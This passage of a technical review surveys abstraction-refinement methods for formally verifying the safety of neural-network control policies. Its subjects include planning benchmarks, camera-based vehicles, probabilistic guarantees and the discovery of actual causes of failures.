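Without the wall, the robot could move down from column 0, but the policy selects "right" there. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness. The program detects it by applying the network to each state in the run and comparing the network's choices with the path's actions. If they all match, the violation is real.

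If they don't match, the program must separate the state where the policy chose differently from the witness, the state in the same group that the solver found when it built the transition. The program can do this in two ways:

- Witness splitting adds predicates that separate the two states. If the witness is column 7, the new predicate is x < 7. In columns 0 to 6, the policy never selects "down" and never moves right from column 6, so the robot can't leave this group. One refinement completes the proof.
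- Concretization exclusion separates the failed state from all other states. In the example, it would separate columns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time before the proof succeeded.

Witness splitting depends on which witness the solver returns. If it returned column 9, the first split would be x < 9, and the loop would need up to two more rounds.

Because the program tests only one run per round, it can miss a real violation that follows the same actions from another start state. It then rules out the failed run and can find the real violation in a later round. The state variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the number of states is finite, and Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always reaches the right answer given enough time.

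### Results on planning tasks

They tested the loop on three kinds of task. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain positions of the sliding tiles are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. For the first two tasks, only some policies took the cost of moves into account.

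The table shows the times in seconds with witness splitting. The limits were 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Every result not marked "unsafe" is a proof of safety.

| Task | 16 per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | 29,156 | no answer | no answer |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | 281 (unsafe) | 39,868 | 42,286 |
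| 4 blocks, with costs | 370 | 604 | 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | 2,413 | 1,324 | no answer |
| 8 blocks, with costs | 169 (unsafe) | no answer | no answer |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | 8,039 (unsafe) | no answer | no answer |
| Transport | 1.3 (unsafe) | 64 (unsafe) | 1.4 (unsafe) |

The loop proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and left seven undecided. Increasing the number of blocks from four to eight raised the time for the smallest network from nine seconds to about eight hours.

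The baseline was nuXmv, a general model checker, with the network written out as constraints. None of its six methods proved any policy safe, though all except bounded model checking, which covers only runs of limited length, can do so in principle. Two of the six were general versions of predicate abstraction with refinement, and together they settled only one of the 27 cases.

At least one nuXmv method found each of the six violations, and the fastest was quicker than the loop on three. It took 8 seconds on the unsafe eight-block policy, compared with 169 for the loop, but 246 seconds on the smallest Transport network, compared with 1.3 for the loop. All six violations take four steps or fewer, which suits bounded model checking.

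The program first explores the groups whose predicate values are closest to those of an unsafe state. Without this rule, the loop solved seven fewer cases.

Abstraction isn't always necessary. Racetrack, one of the 2022 tasks, has relatively few states, and the 2023 paper left it out because listing them all was easy. Across all the 2022 tasks, though, the method with hand-picked predicates could outperform both listing every state and a bounded check.

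*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes two other limits of the 2022 method, which requires full access to the network and a formal model of the task. The automated version has the same two limits.

### Choosing predicates to suit the policy

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable that differs between the two states, even variables that don't affect the policy's choice. If the robot in the grid also had a battery, for example, the program might split the states by charge as well as by column.

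In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to add predicates only for variables relevant to the policy's choice. Starting from the witness, their program moves some variables towards their values in the failed state and uses a solver to check whether the policy's choice can change. If it can't, those variables are irrelevant. The program searches for the smallest change that makes at least one variable relevant. They also tried splitting at other points between the witness and the failed state instead of at the witness.

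They compared seven versions on 18 cases, running each version ten times with different random seeds. At least one version solved 16 of the cases. Of these, the versions that searched for relevant variables were fastest on seven, and those that used all the variables were fastest on five. Selection by a simpler measure of which variable affects the outputs most was fastest on three, and random selection was fastest on one.

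No method was clearly best in these results. On nine cases, all seven versions, including random selection, had average times of the same order of magnitude. The times also varied widely between seeds. The search for relevant variables added fewer predicates for policy-induced spuriousness, as intended, but the loop needed more rounds and usually ended with about as many predicates in total.

### Policies that are safe only because they stop

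The policies in these experiments could select actions that were impossible in the current state. When one did, the run ended, and the policy counted as safe if it hadn't yet reached an unsafe state. In the grid with the wall, a policy that selected "down" in column 0 would therefore count as safe, although the robot would never move.

In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) restricted the policy's choice to possible actions, as engineers commonly do when they use such policies. The two 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 program had proved safe were unsafe under this rule.

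The restriction makes the queries harder because whether the policy selects an action then also depends on which other actions are possible. On the smallest four-block case, a direct implementation took 8,550 seconds and an improved one took 17 seconds. Even the improved version found no answer within the limits for the six-block policy with 64 neurons per layer and costs ignored. Without the restriction, that case took 613 seconds.

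### Training on the abstract states

Policy-induced spuriousness occurs because the policy can select different actions within one group. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by choosing the groups before training. It divides the range of each state variable into intervals, and the resulting boxes of states are the groups. The network receives the lower and upper bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so it must select the same action everywhere in the box.

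The verifier can then find the policy's action for a whole box by running the network once. It doesn't need to analyse the neurons, so the size of the network has little effect on the verification time. This rounding is part of the controller that engineers would use, unlike the rounding in Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu proof.

The abstraction is exact for the policy, but the dynamics still introduce error. One of the paper's tasks is to drive a car up a hill. Suppose a box contains positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02, and the action is 0.001. The next position is p + v, and the next velocity is

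v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p)

The next position therefore lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which doesn't match its formula.) If all the boxes are the same size, this range overlaps four of them, and the verifier treats each one as fully reachable. The following step includes positions up to 0.4, although the car can't yet be beyond 0.22.

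If a property fails, the program halves the boxes where the failure occurs, but only along the variables the property mentions. It then continues training on the smaller boxes and checks the property again. Unlike the standard loop, it never tests whether a counterexample is spurious, so it may retrain the policy to avoid a problem that doesn't exist. Training can also change the policy in every round, so the finite-state argument doesn't guarantee that the loop ends.

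Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. They used Verisig 2.0, a tool that bounds the reachable states of systems with neural controllers, to check conventionally trained networks on the same tasks. Trainify completed all 16 proofs. Verisig completed eight, couldn't decide two and didn't support the properties in the other six. In simulations, the conventionally trained networks violated the property in three of the eight cases that Verisig didn't prove.

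The table shows some verification times in seconds. B1 is a standard nonlinear control problem, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

| Property | Hidden layers | Trainify, average per round | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 27 | 46 |
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29 | 3,709 |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89 | 4.6 |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28 |
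| Tora stays within limits | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora stays within limits | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Trainify's times barely changed with network size, while Verisig's rose sharply, but Verisig was faster on both B1 networks. The figures are averages per round, so they don't measure the total time. Trainify may need several rounds, each of which also includes training.

The policies lost little reward compared with conventionally trained ones. Their average reward was higher in four cases, equal in four and lower in two. Both decreases were on a task called B2, where the reward fell from −26 to −29 with the small network and from −24 to −27 with the large one.

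Trainify assumes that engineers know the dynamics exactly and that each action has only one possible outcome. It finds the range of next states with a numerical optimiser, which can miss the true maximum of a nonlinear function, so the proof might not be sound. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that systems with many dimensions may need a different abstraction. An existing policy needs retraining before the method can verify it.

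### Bounding the probability of failure

The 2023 loop treats every possible outcome of an action as equally important, however unlikely. For policies that can't avoid all risk, a bound on the probability of failure would be more useful. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers policies that choose actions at random. It splits groups of states until the bounds on each action's probability are tight enough, but it follows the system for only a fixed number of steps.

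*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removed the limit on the number of steps for policies that always select the same action in the same state. Its program can prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a given threshold, even if any uncertainty without known probabilities resolves in the worst possible way.

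A counterexample is now a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit, so it can be spurious in another way. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths, each with a probability of 0.2. Their combined probability is 0.4, which exceeds the limit. But if one path is possible only from start state A and the other only from start state B, the real probability is 0.2 from either state. The program then adds predicates that separate the two start states.

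The group tested the method on versions of the earlier tasks with dangerous random events, such as blocks that sometimes fall onto the table. The program finished 16 of 32 cases within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For one four-block policy, it proved in about two hours that the worst-case probability of failure is between 0.17 and 0.19.

That is the strongest safety guarantee among the 16 finished cases. For ten of the others, the program proved that the worst-case probability is at least 0.95, so it mostly showed that policies were dangerous. It also produced bounds for the 16 unfinished cases, but many were as wide as 0.1 to 1. Of five general probabilistic model checkers, only one solved any case, and it took 180 seconds on a policy that the new method handled in less than 80.

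Policies with memory are even harder to prove safe. Their actions depend on what happened earlier in the run, which the network stores as a list of internal numbers. Marzari and colleagues explain that current abstractions can include combinations of these numbers that no real run would produce, which leads to more spurious counterexamples.

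## Camera perception and other parts without an exact model

The policies in the previous section received the exact state as input. A vehicle with a camera receives an image instead, so a safety proof also needs a model of which images the camera can produce in each state. Nobody has a complete model of this. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a lane-keeping car, whose images depend on the lighting, the texture of the road and the colour of the lane markers as well as on the car's position. Checking every possible image is also infeasible, because there are about 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

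The robustness checks from earlier sections, which limit how much each pixel can change, don't solve the problem. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. A limit loose enough to allow this would also allow a huge number of images that no camera would take.

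Some researchers therefore use a synthetic scene, where a program can compute the camera's image. Others ignore the images and assume a bound on the errors in the network's estimates. A third group estimates a model of perception from data.

### Interval images

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues verify vehicles in three-dimensional computer-graphics scenes. A scene is a list of triangles with coloured corners. The vehicle has one camera, which always points in the same direction. At each step a neural network classifies the camera's image as, for example, "left", "straight" or "right", and the vehicle moves that way for a fixed time. The system is safe if every run from a given start region reaches the target without hitting a triangle.

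To draw an ordinary image from one camera position, a renderer projects each triangle onto a grid of pixels. For each pixel the triangle covers, it records a colour and a depth (the distance from the camera). Where several triangles cover the same pixel, the pixel takes the colour of the nearest one.

An interval image does the same for a whole region of camera positions. Each pixel has a lowest and a highest value for red, green and blue, and together these ranges cover every image the camera could take from the region. The program computes them in two steps:

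1. For each triangle, find all the ways it can appear from the region, and record the range of colours and depths at each pixel. If the triangle covers a pixel from only some positions, the range also includes the background colour and an infinite depth.
2. For each pixel, find the triangle with the smallest maximum depth. Ignore every triangle that is certainly farther away than this, and merge the colour ranges of the rest.

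In the paper's example, a red triangle is 10 to 10.5 units away and a green one is about 20 units away, in front of a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every position in the region. The red triangle's depth there is at most 10.5, so the program ignores the green triangle and the pixel stays purely red. Another pixel shows red from only some positions, so the program has to merge red, green and white, and the pixel's red, green and blue values each range from 0 to 255. The interval image is therefore an over-approximation, since these ranges include the three real colours but also blue, which the camera would never see.

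### Following the vehicle through the scene

The program computes an interval image for the start region. It then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to check, for each direction, whether any image within the intervals could make the network choose it. The program moves the region in every direction that remains possible and repeats the process from each new region. If no region hits a triangle on its way to the target, every real run is safe.

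If a region does hit a triangle, the collision may be spurious. The program takes the part of the region that would collide and traces it back to the last step at which the network had more than one possible direction. It computes a new interval image for this smaller part, with three possible results:

- The network can't choose the direction that led to the collision, so the collision is spurious.
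- The network can choose only that direction, so the program traces the region further back. If no earlier choice remains, the collision is real.
- The network could choose that direction or another, so the program splits the region into small cubes and checks each one.

After a set number of splits, the program switches to a slower exact method, which divides a region into parts within which the camera always takes the same image. Habeeb and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is sound and complete for the scene. Unlike the standard refinement loop, it splits regions only to check whether a particular collision is real, and doesn't rebuild the abstraction after each false alarm.

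### Results in synthetic scenes

Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The quadcopter's images are only 49 by 49 pixels. They compared the method with AirVerif, an earlier tool that uses the exact division into identical images throughout.

The new tool finished 28 cases, proving 21 safe and finding real collisions in seven. AirVerif finished 15 of the 28. Habeeb and colleagues count AirVerif as clearly faster in five cases and the new tool in four, but according to the times in their table, AirVerif was faster in 12 of the 15. The new tool's advantage is in complex scenes, as AirVerif finished none of the 12 scenes with more than 700 edges. The table shows some of the proofs.

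| Scene | Edges | AirVerif | Interval images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test scene 2 | 39 | 126 s | 11,340 s |
| Small test scene 5 | 186 | 1,096 s | 527 s |
| Small test scene 7 | 636 | 1,658 s | 17,100 s |
| Buildings | 5,187 | no answer | 48 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | no answer | 36 hours |
| London streets | 68,400 | no answer | 82 hours |

In the buildings scene, AirVerif ran for more than nine hours on the start region alone and found only 22 of the region's parts. The new tool computed the region's interval image in three minutes.

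Only one of the 21 proofs, the one for the 39-edge scene, needed refinement. There, the program split regions into 240 pieces to rule out three spurious collisions. In the London scene, the program couldn't exclude any direction in any of the 403 regions it explored. That proof therefore covers every possible sequence of turns and would hold for any network that chooses between the same three directions.

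The proofs also start from tiny regions, usually a cube one centimetre wide, and cover short trips to a target 6.5 to 10.5 metres away. Five further runs with the target at 25.5 metres ended without an answer after 20 hours, although Habeeb and colleagues expect they would finish eventually.

The guarantee is exact for the synthetic scene, as long as nothing in the scene moves and the camera never turns. Whether it applies to a real road depends on how well the scene matches the road. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which most simulated failures also occurred on a real track and most runs that were safe in simulation were safe there too, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the guarantee holds on a real road.

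Estornell and colleagues use geometry differently, dividing an image into objects and describing how each one moves as the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms, the first arm rotates, while the second rotates and also shifts with the end of the first. From these movements, the program computes linear bounds on every pixel. These bounds keep some of the connection between a pixel's colour and the vehicle's position, which interval images lose, just as the ranges in the lane example lost the connection between position and action. They tested the method on three standard control tasks with simple drawn images, so it's unclear how well it would handle a scene with thousands of triangles.

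### Assuming a bound on perception errors

Hsieh treats the camera and the network as one component that takes the true position and outputs an estimate of it, so the proof needs no model of the images. Correctness is also easy to define, because the true position is known in a simulator.

A perception contract is a bound on the perception component's error. The methods in earlier sections build an abstraction that is certain to cover the full model, then check whether it is safe. With contracts, engineers first search for an error bound that keeps the system safe, then test how often the real component stays within it.

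The vehicle from the previous section's lane example shows how this works. It now steers by an estimate x + e, where x is its true position and e is the error. Its action is −(x + e)/2, so its next position is

x − (x + e)/2 = (x − e)/2

The vehicle stays between −1 and 1 if the error e lies between x − 2 and x + 2. In the centre of the lane, where x = 0, any error from −2 to 2 is safe. At the right edge, where x = 1, the safe range is −1 to 3. Overestimates can be larger than underestimates there because they make the vehicle steer back more sharply. A good contract therefore depends on the true position.

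If every estimate meets this contract, the vehicle never leaves the lane. But suppose only 98% of estimates meet it in tests. If the errors are independent, a 100-step run has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of meeting it at every step. The proof doesn't cover the other runs, though they may still be safe because one bad estimate doesn't necessarily push the vehicle out of the lane.

Hsieh calls such a contract an approximate abstraction and applies the idea to a lane-tracking car, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and a formation of drones. In each case, simulations measured how closely the real perception component matched the abstraction.

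### Turning error rates into a Markov chain

A contract gives no estimate of the risk once a component breaks it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from data. Its main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centreline. The plane fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

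They build the model as follows:

1. Divide the plane's possible states into 15 groups, using five ranges for position and three for heading.
2. For each group, run the network on a set of test images and count how often it produces each estimate. Divide by the number of images to get probabilities.
3. Combine these probabilities with the controller and the dynamics to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

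The network's size hardly matters, because the program only runs it and never analyses its neurons. However, the results depend heavily on the choice of images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In dark images with the plane centred and pointing straight ahead, it reported a heading error to one side 621 times and gave the right answer only 499 times.

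Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate chain for each lighting condition. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each, for a plane that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
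| One chain for all images | 30.7% |

A single chain built from all the images gives a figure about ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

Engineers may not know the order of lighting conditions in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting probabilities under which each period fails with probability at most ε. If the planes that survive a period always meet the same condition at its end, then k periods in any order fail with probability at most

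1 − (1 − ε)^k

They proved this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark periods. The bound is 52% after two periods and 84% after five, so it is valid but not very useful here.

Analyzing the periods separately saves time only for long sequences. Watson and colleagues took 80 seconds to prepare the two chains and almost no time to combine them. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, took 7 seconds for two bright periods but 482 seconds for 64.

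In a second example, a simulated race car failed with probability 7% on a track with four right turns and 34% on one with four left turns. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact numbers too seriously, since the models are coarse, but engineers could use a difference this large to see where to improve the car.

The chain's probabilities are estimates that could be too high or too low, so the chain is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. It also draws a new perception error at every step, so it assigns a low probability to the same mistake occurring many times in a row. A real network may repeat a mistake this way because consecutive images of a taxiway look much alike.

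### Adding confidence intervals

If 200 test images produce no error of a certain kind, a Markov chain built from these counts gives that error a probability of zero. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence intervals instead of single probabilities. The model checker then uses the worst probabilities within the intervals, and the worst next state wherever grouping states into tiles leaves several possibilities.

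The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence in the data, such as 95%, the probability of a safe run is at least some computed value. The published program adjusts its intervals for the number of possible estimates in each tile but not for the number of tiles, so the stated confidence appears to apply to each tile separately and not to the whole model.

In one experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it perceives with noise. The model has 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. For one setting, the model put the probability of success between 58% and 100%. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, so the lower bound was far too low.

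Smaller tiles can raise the lower bound a lot. In a separate test, it rose from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units, while the checking time increased only from about 8 to 15 seconds.

Peper and colleagues also verified a version of the mountain-car task in which the controller estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. They report a success probability of at least 99.91% from two starting states, but in both the car is already at or near top speed and at most about four steps from the goal.

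### Generating the images with a small network

Researchers can model the camera with a second neural network that generates images, instead of modelling the perception network's errors. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small network to generate the camera's view from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. Each condition has a fixed range, and the proof has to cover all combinations within these ranges. The guarantee is therefore for the worst case, not a probability, despite the word "stochastic" in the title.

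Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary their output using random numbers with no direct physical meaning. Engineers can't tell from a proof over a range of those numbers which weather or lighting it covers.

The main test is an emergency-braking system that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first samples runs to look for a failure. If it finds none, it bounds the states the car can reach at each step and splits inputs or neurons where the bounds are too loose. For the cells still unresolved, it also works backwards from the unsafe states.

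The table compares this procedure with the best earlier verifier, by Cai, Fan and Bak.

| Image generator | Verifier | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

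On the grey images, the new procedure took less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells the earlier verifier had proved safe. Nearly all the remaining time went into cells the earlier verifier couldn't decide. Adaptive refinement and better-tuned bounds together accounted for only 551 of the 6,536 proofs, while the backward analysis accounted for 3,774.

For the colour images, the program hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

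The number of unsafe cells is high mostly because many starting states leave the car too little room to stop. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the starting states, the obstacle is closer than that, so no camera or controller could prevent a collision.

The colour world model has 29,000 parameters, yet its images resemble unseen test images more closely than a GAN's images do, and the GAN has 3.86 million parameters. However, all the images come from a driving simulator, and no proof connects the generated images to images from a real camera.

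The colour results also use a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The original type, which uses attention, was more accurate, with a distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the simpler one. But in about 10 GPU-hours, the program could verify only 10 cells with the attention network, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

### Building a model from simulated runs

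Sometimes engineers can simulate a system but have no usable equations for any part of it. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) builds an abstract model of the whole system from simulations. They tested the method on AI controllers for a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a chemical reactor.

Mosaic runs 20,000 simulations of each system. It compresses each state to three numbers and divides the range of each number into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 groups of states. It then counts how often the system moves from one group to another under each control action. The result is a Markov decision process, which models both the choice of action and the probability of each move that could follow. Mosaic treats a group as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe or too close to unsafe.

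Mosaic refines the model without counterexamples, by finding groups of states in which the safety margin varies too much. It then trains a classifier to separate the safe states in each group from the unsafe ones, and splits the group accordingly.

For five cruise-control systems, the model's safety label was right for 83% to 91% of the states in new simulations. This is too inaccurate for a proof, and the model also lacks any transition that never occurred in the simulations. Xie and colleagues instead use it to guide a search for inputs that make the system fail. A simulation confirms each failure, so a bad model can slow the search but can't produce a false alarm. They also use the model in a monitor, which computes every five seconds the chance of becoming unsafe within the next ten steps and switches to a conventional controller if that chance exceeds 80%. They report that monitoring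 made the systems safer with little loss of performance.

### Why one run no longer refutes a claim

As with the probabilistic policy checks in the previous section, refuting a claim such as "the probability of failure is below 1%" usually takes several failing runs whose combined probability is at least 1%.

Even a finite set of failing runs can't always refute a false claim about the probability of failure. Suppose that at each step a system has a 25% chance of failing, a 25% chance of stopping safely and a 50% chance of trying again. Its total probability of failure is 25% + 12.5% + 6.25% + …, which is exactly 50%. The claim that the system fails with probability below 50% is therefore false, but the probabilities of any finite set of failing runs add up to less than 50%. A small model that includes the loop for trying again refutes the claim.

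*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) extended CEGAR to such claims and showed that sets of runs, tree-shaped models and Markov chains each fail as counterexamples for some properties. A Markov chain fails because it fixes every choice in advance. For example, refuting the claim that either failure is unlikely whatever the choices, or delay is unlikely whatever the choices, may require one choice that makes failure likely and a different one that makes delay likely.

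In Chadha and Viswanathan's method, a counterexample is a small Markov decision process that violates the property, together with a map that links its states to those of the abstraction. The counterexample is real if the full model can reproduce its behaviour while staying within the groups of states given by the map. Otherwise it is spurious, and the program splits groups much as in the standard loop. Chadha and Viswanathan proved that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete. Finding a minimal one, from which no state or transition can be dropped, takes only polynomial time.

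This loop needs a full model to test the counterexample on. If the probabilities come from data, there is no such model, and splitting a group also splits its data. Suppose a tile has 200 images, none with a certain error, and the program splits it into four tiles with 50 images each. The upper limit on the error rate rises from 1.8% to 7.1% in each new tile. Refinement can therefore weaken a proof unless engineers collect more images, which breaks the monotonicity that most searches for small abstractions rely on. Peper and colleagues avoid this by collecting a fixed number of estimates in every tile, but the total number of estimates grows with the number of tiles. They leave adaptive tiles to future work.

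### When the model is wrong

The main objection to estimated models is that a proof inherits their errors. Estornell and colleagues raise it against learned image generators, which may never produce some of the images a real camera would take. Synthetic scenes and error bounds also rest on assumptions, but different ones:

| Method | What the proof covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Interval images | every run in the scene | the scene and camera match reality |
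| Perception contracts | runs in which every estimate meets the contract | the network's errors stay within the bound |
| Markov chain from error rates | a probability of failure | the measured rates are right, and errors depend only on the current state and conditions |
| Confidence intervals | a bound on that probability | new images come from the same source as the test images |
| World models | all conditions within the chosen ranges | generated images match the camera's |

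Confidence intervals account for having too few images, but not for a change of surroundings. To address such a change, Peper and colleagues collect new data where the system will operate. For each tile, they treat all possible error rates as equally likely, then update this belief with the new data. They then compute the probability that the new rates lie within the old intervals.

In Peper and colleagues' experiment, this probability was between 65% and 78% for four unchanged environments and zero for ten changed ones. But the test was easy, because the changes were large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. They left out smaller changes because they couldn't determine whether the old model still applied. They also used the median over all tiles, so up to half the tiles could have had lower values. Their theorem for new environments covers the most cautious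 version, which uses the worst tile.

A monitor can react to problems that the tests missed, but Mosaic's monitor relies on the same kind of estimated model, which mislabelled 9% to 17% of the cruise-control states. The monitor also needs a reliable backup controller and has to switch to it in time. In the braking example, switching does not help once the car is too close to stop.

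## Finding causes and explanations in a smaller model

When a verifier finds a run that breaks a safety property, engineers still have to work out which decision caused the failure. When it proves that a network's answer stays the same for a whole range of inputs, they may want to know which input features are enough to guarantee that answer. Programs can search for these causes and features, and abstraction makes the models they search smaller.

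### What counts as the cause of a failure

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024), Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour look for the cause of one particular failure, not for the general causes of such failures. They adapt a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to sets of runs. A decision is an actual cause of a failure if:

1. In at least one run, the decision happened and the failure followed.
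2. In at least one other run, neither happened, so the failure was avoidable.
3. In every run similar to the failed one, the failure follows whenever the decision happens.

Halpern and Pearl also require that a cause contain nothing unnecessary. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour leave this out, so their causes may include irrelevant details.

Their main example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag at position 0.6. The car starts at position 0 with a velocity of 0.02. In one run, the network accelerates the car to the right at the first step, and the car never reaches the flag. In another, the network accelerates it to the left, and the car gains momentum on the opposite slope and reaches the flag. A third run has the same positions, velocities and actions as the failed run, and also fails. Accelerating to the right at the first step is therefore an actual cause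 of the failure.

The claim about all similar runs is trivial here, because a run with the same positions must also end short of the flag. It matters more if something else can vary, such as wind. Suppose two runs count as similar if they start at the same position and velocity. If a tailwind can carry the car to the flag after it accelerates to the right, the decision to accelerate right no longer guarantees failure, so it isn't a cause under this definition.

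### Why one abstraction isn't enough

The definition combines claims that a run exists with a claim about all runs, and these need different abstractions.

If an under-approximation includes a failed run and a successful one, both exist in the full model. But the under-approximation may leave out the run with the tailwind, so it can't show that the decision always leads to failure.

If the decision always leads to failure in an over-approximation, it always leads to failure in the full model too. But a successful run in the over-approximation may not exist in the full model, so it doesn't prove that the failure was avoidable.

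Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour therefore use both:

1. Take a small share of the recorded runs as the under-approximation, and search it for a candidate cause, with one run where the failure follows it and one where neither happens. If there is none, add more runs and search again.
2. Build an over-approximation by merging states that are closer together than a chosen threshold. Check whether the candidate leads to failure in every similar run, and return it if so.
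3. If the check fails, remove abstract states that the full model doesn't have and check again, or return to step 1 with more runs.

Merging states carelessly could hide the cause. Two Mountain Car states may have the same position and velocity but different actions, one leading to failure and the other to success. The program keeps such states separate once it identifies the action as a possible cause.

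### Sound but not complete

Any cause the program returns is also a cause in the full model. The failed run and the successful run both exist in the full model because they come from the under-approximation. If the full model also had a similar run in which the decision didn't lead to failure, the over-approximation would contain a matching run, and the check in step 2 would have failed.

At this point, the published proof incorrectly negates "if the decision happens, the failure follows". The argument above avoids this error, provided that merging never changes whether the decision or the failure occurs, or which runs count as similar.

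The method isn't complete, because it may never stop. If a candidate fails the check on the full model, no refinement of the over-approximation can make it pass. The program must then try another candidate, and it isn't guaranteed to find a suitable one. A cause may exist even if the program returns none.

The guarantee also covers only the recorded runs. If engineers never recorded a run with a tailwind, the program could return a cause that such a run would have ruled out.

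### Times on recorded runs

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour tested the method on three simulated systems. The first was Mountain Car, with runs from 47 neural networks. The second was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, with runs from more than 570 networks. The third was an F-16 autopilot with a conventional controller. They ran the search with Z3, a general-purpose solver, and with ordinary data-search tools, each with and without abstraction.

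With abstraction, the search processed up to 80,000 Lunar Lander runs in under 250 seconds. Without it, Z3 reached the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs and the data-search tools reached it at 55,000, so abstraction made the search at least about five times faster for 80,000 runs. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour report similar patterns for the other systems and describe the overall gain as several orders of magnitude.

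The size of the first under-approximation greatly affected the running time. On 1,000 Mountain Car runs, the data-search version needed 28 refinements and 1,024 milliseconds when it started with 1% of the runs, but only two refinements and 102 milliseconds when it started with 10%.

Some of the causes are easy to interpret. In two Lunar Lander runs, the spacecraft drifted to the same point left of the pad. One controller fired the left engine, which pushed the spacecraft back to the right, and it landed safely. The other fired the main engine, which caused the spacecraft to miss the pad.

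An F-16 example is less convincing. One flight began its climb with the throttle at 0.64 and later broke a safety limit, while another began at 0 and succeeded. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour identify the initial decision as the cause, but later commands also differed between the flights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial decision.

### Causes that make failure more likely

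In a noisy system, the same decision can lead to failure in some runs and success in others. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) therefore uses a probabilistic definition of cause. Reaching a state is a cause if failure by way of that state is more likely than failure without it.

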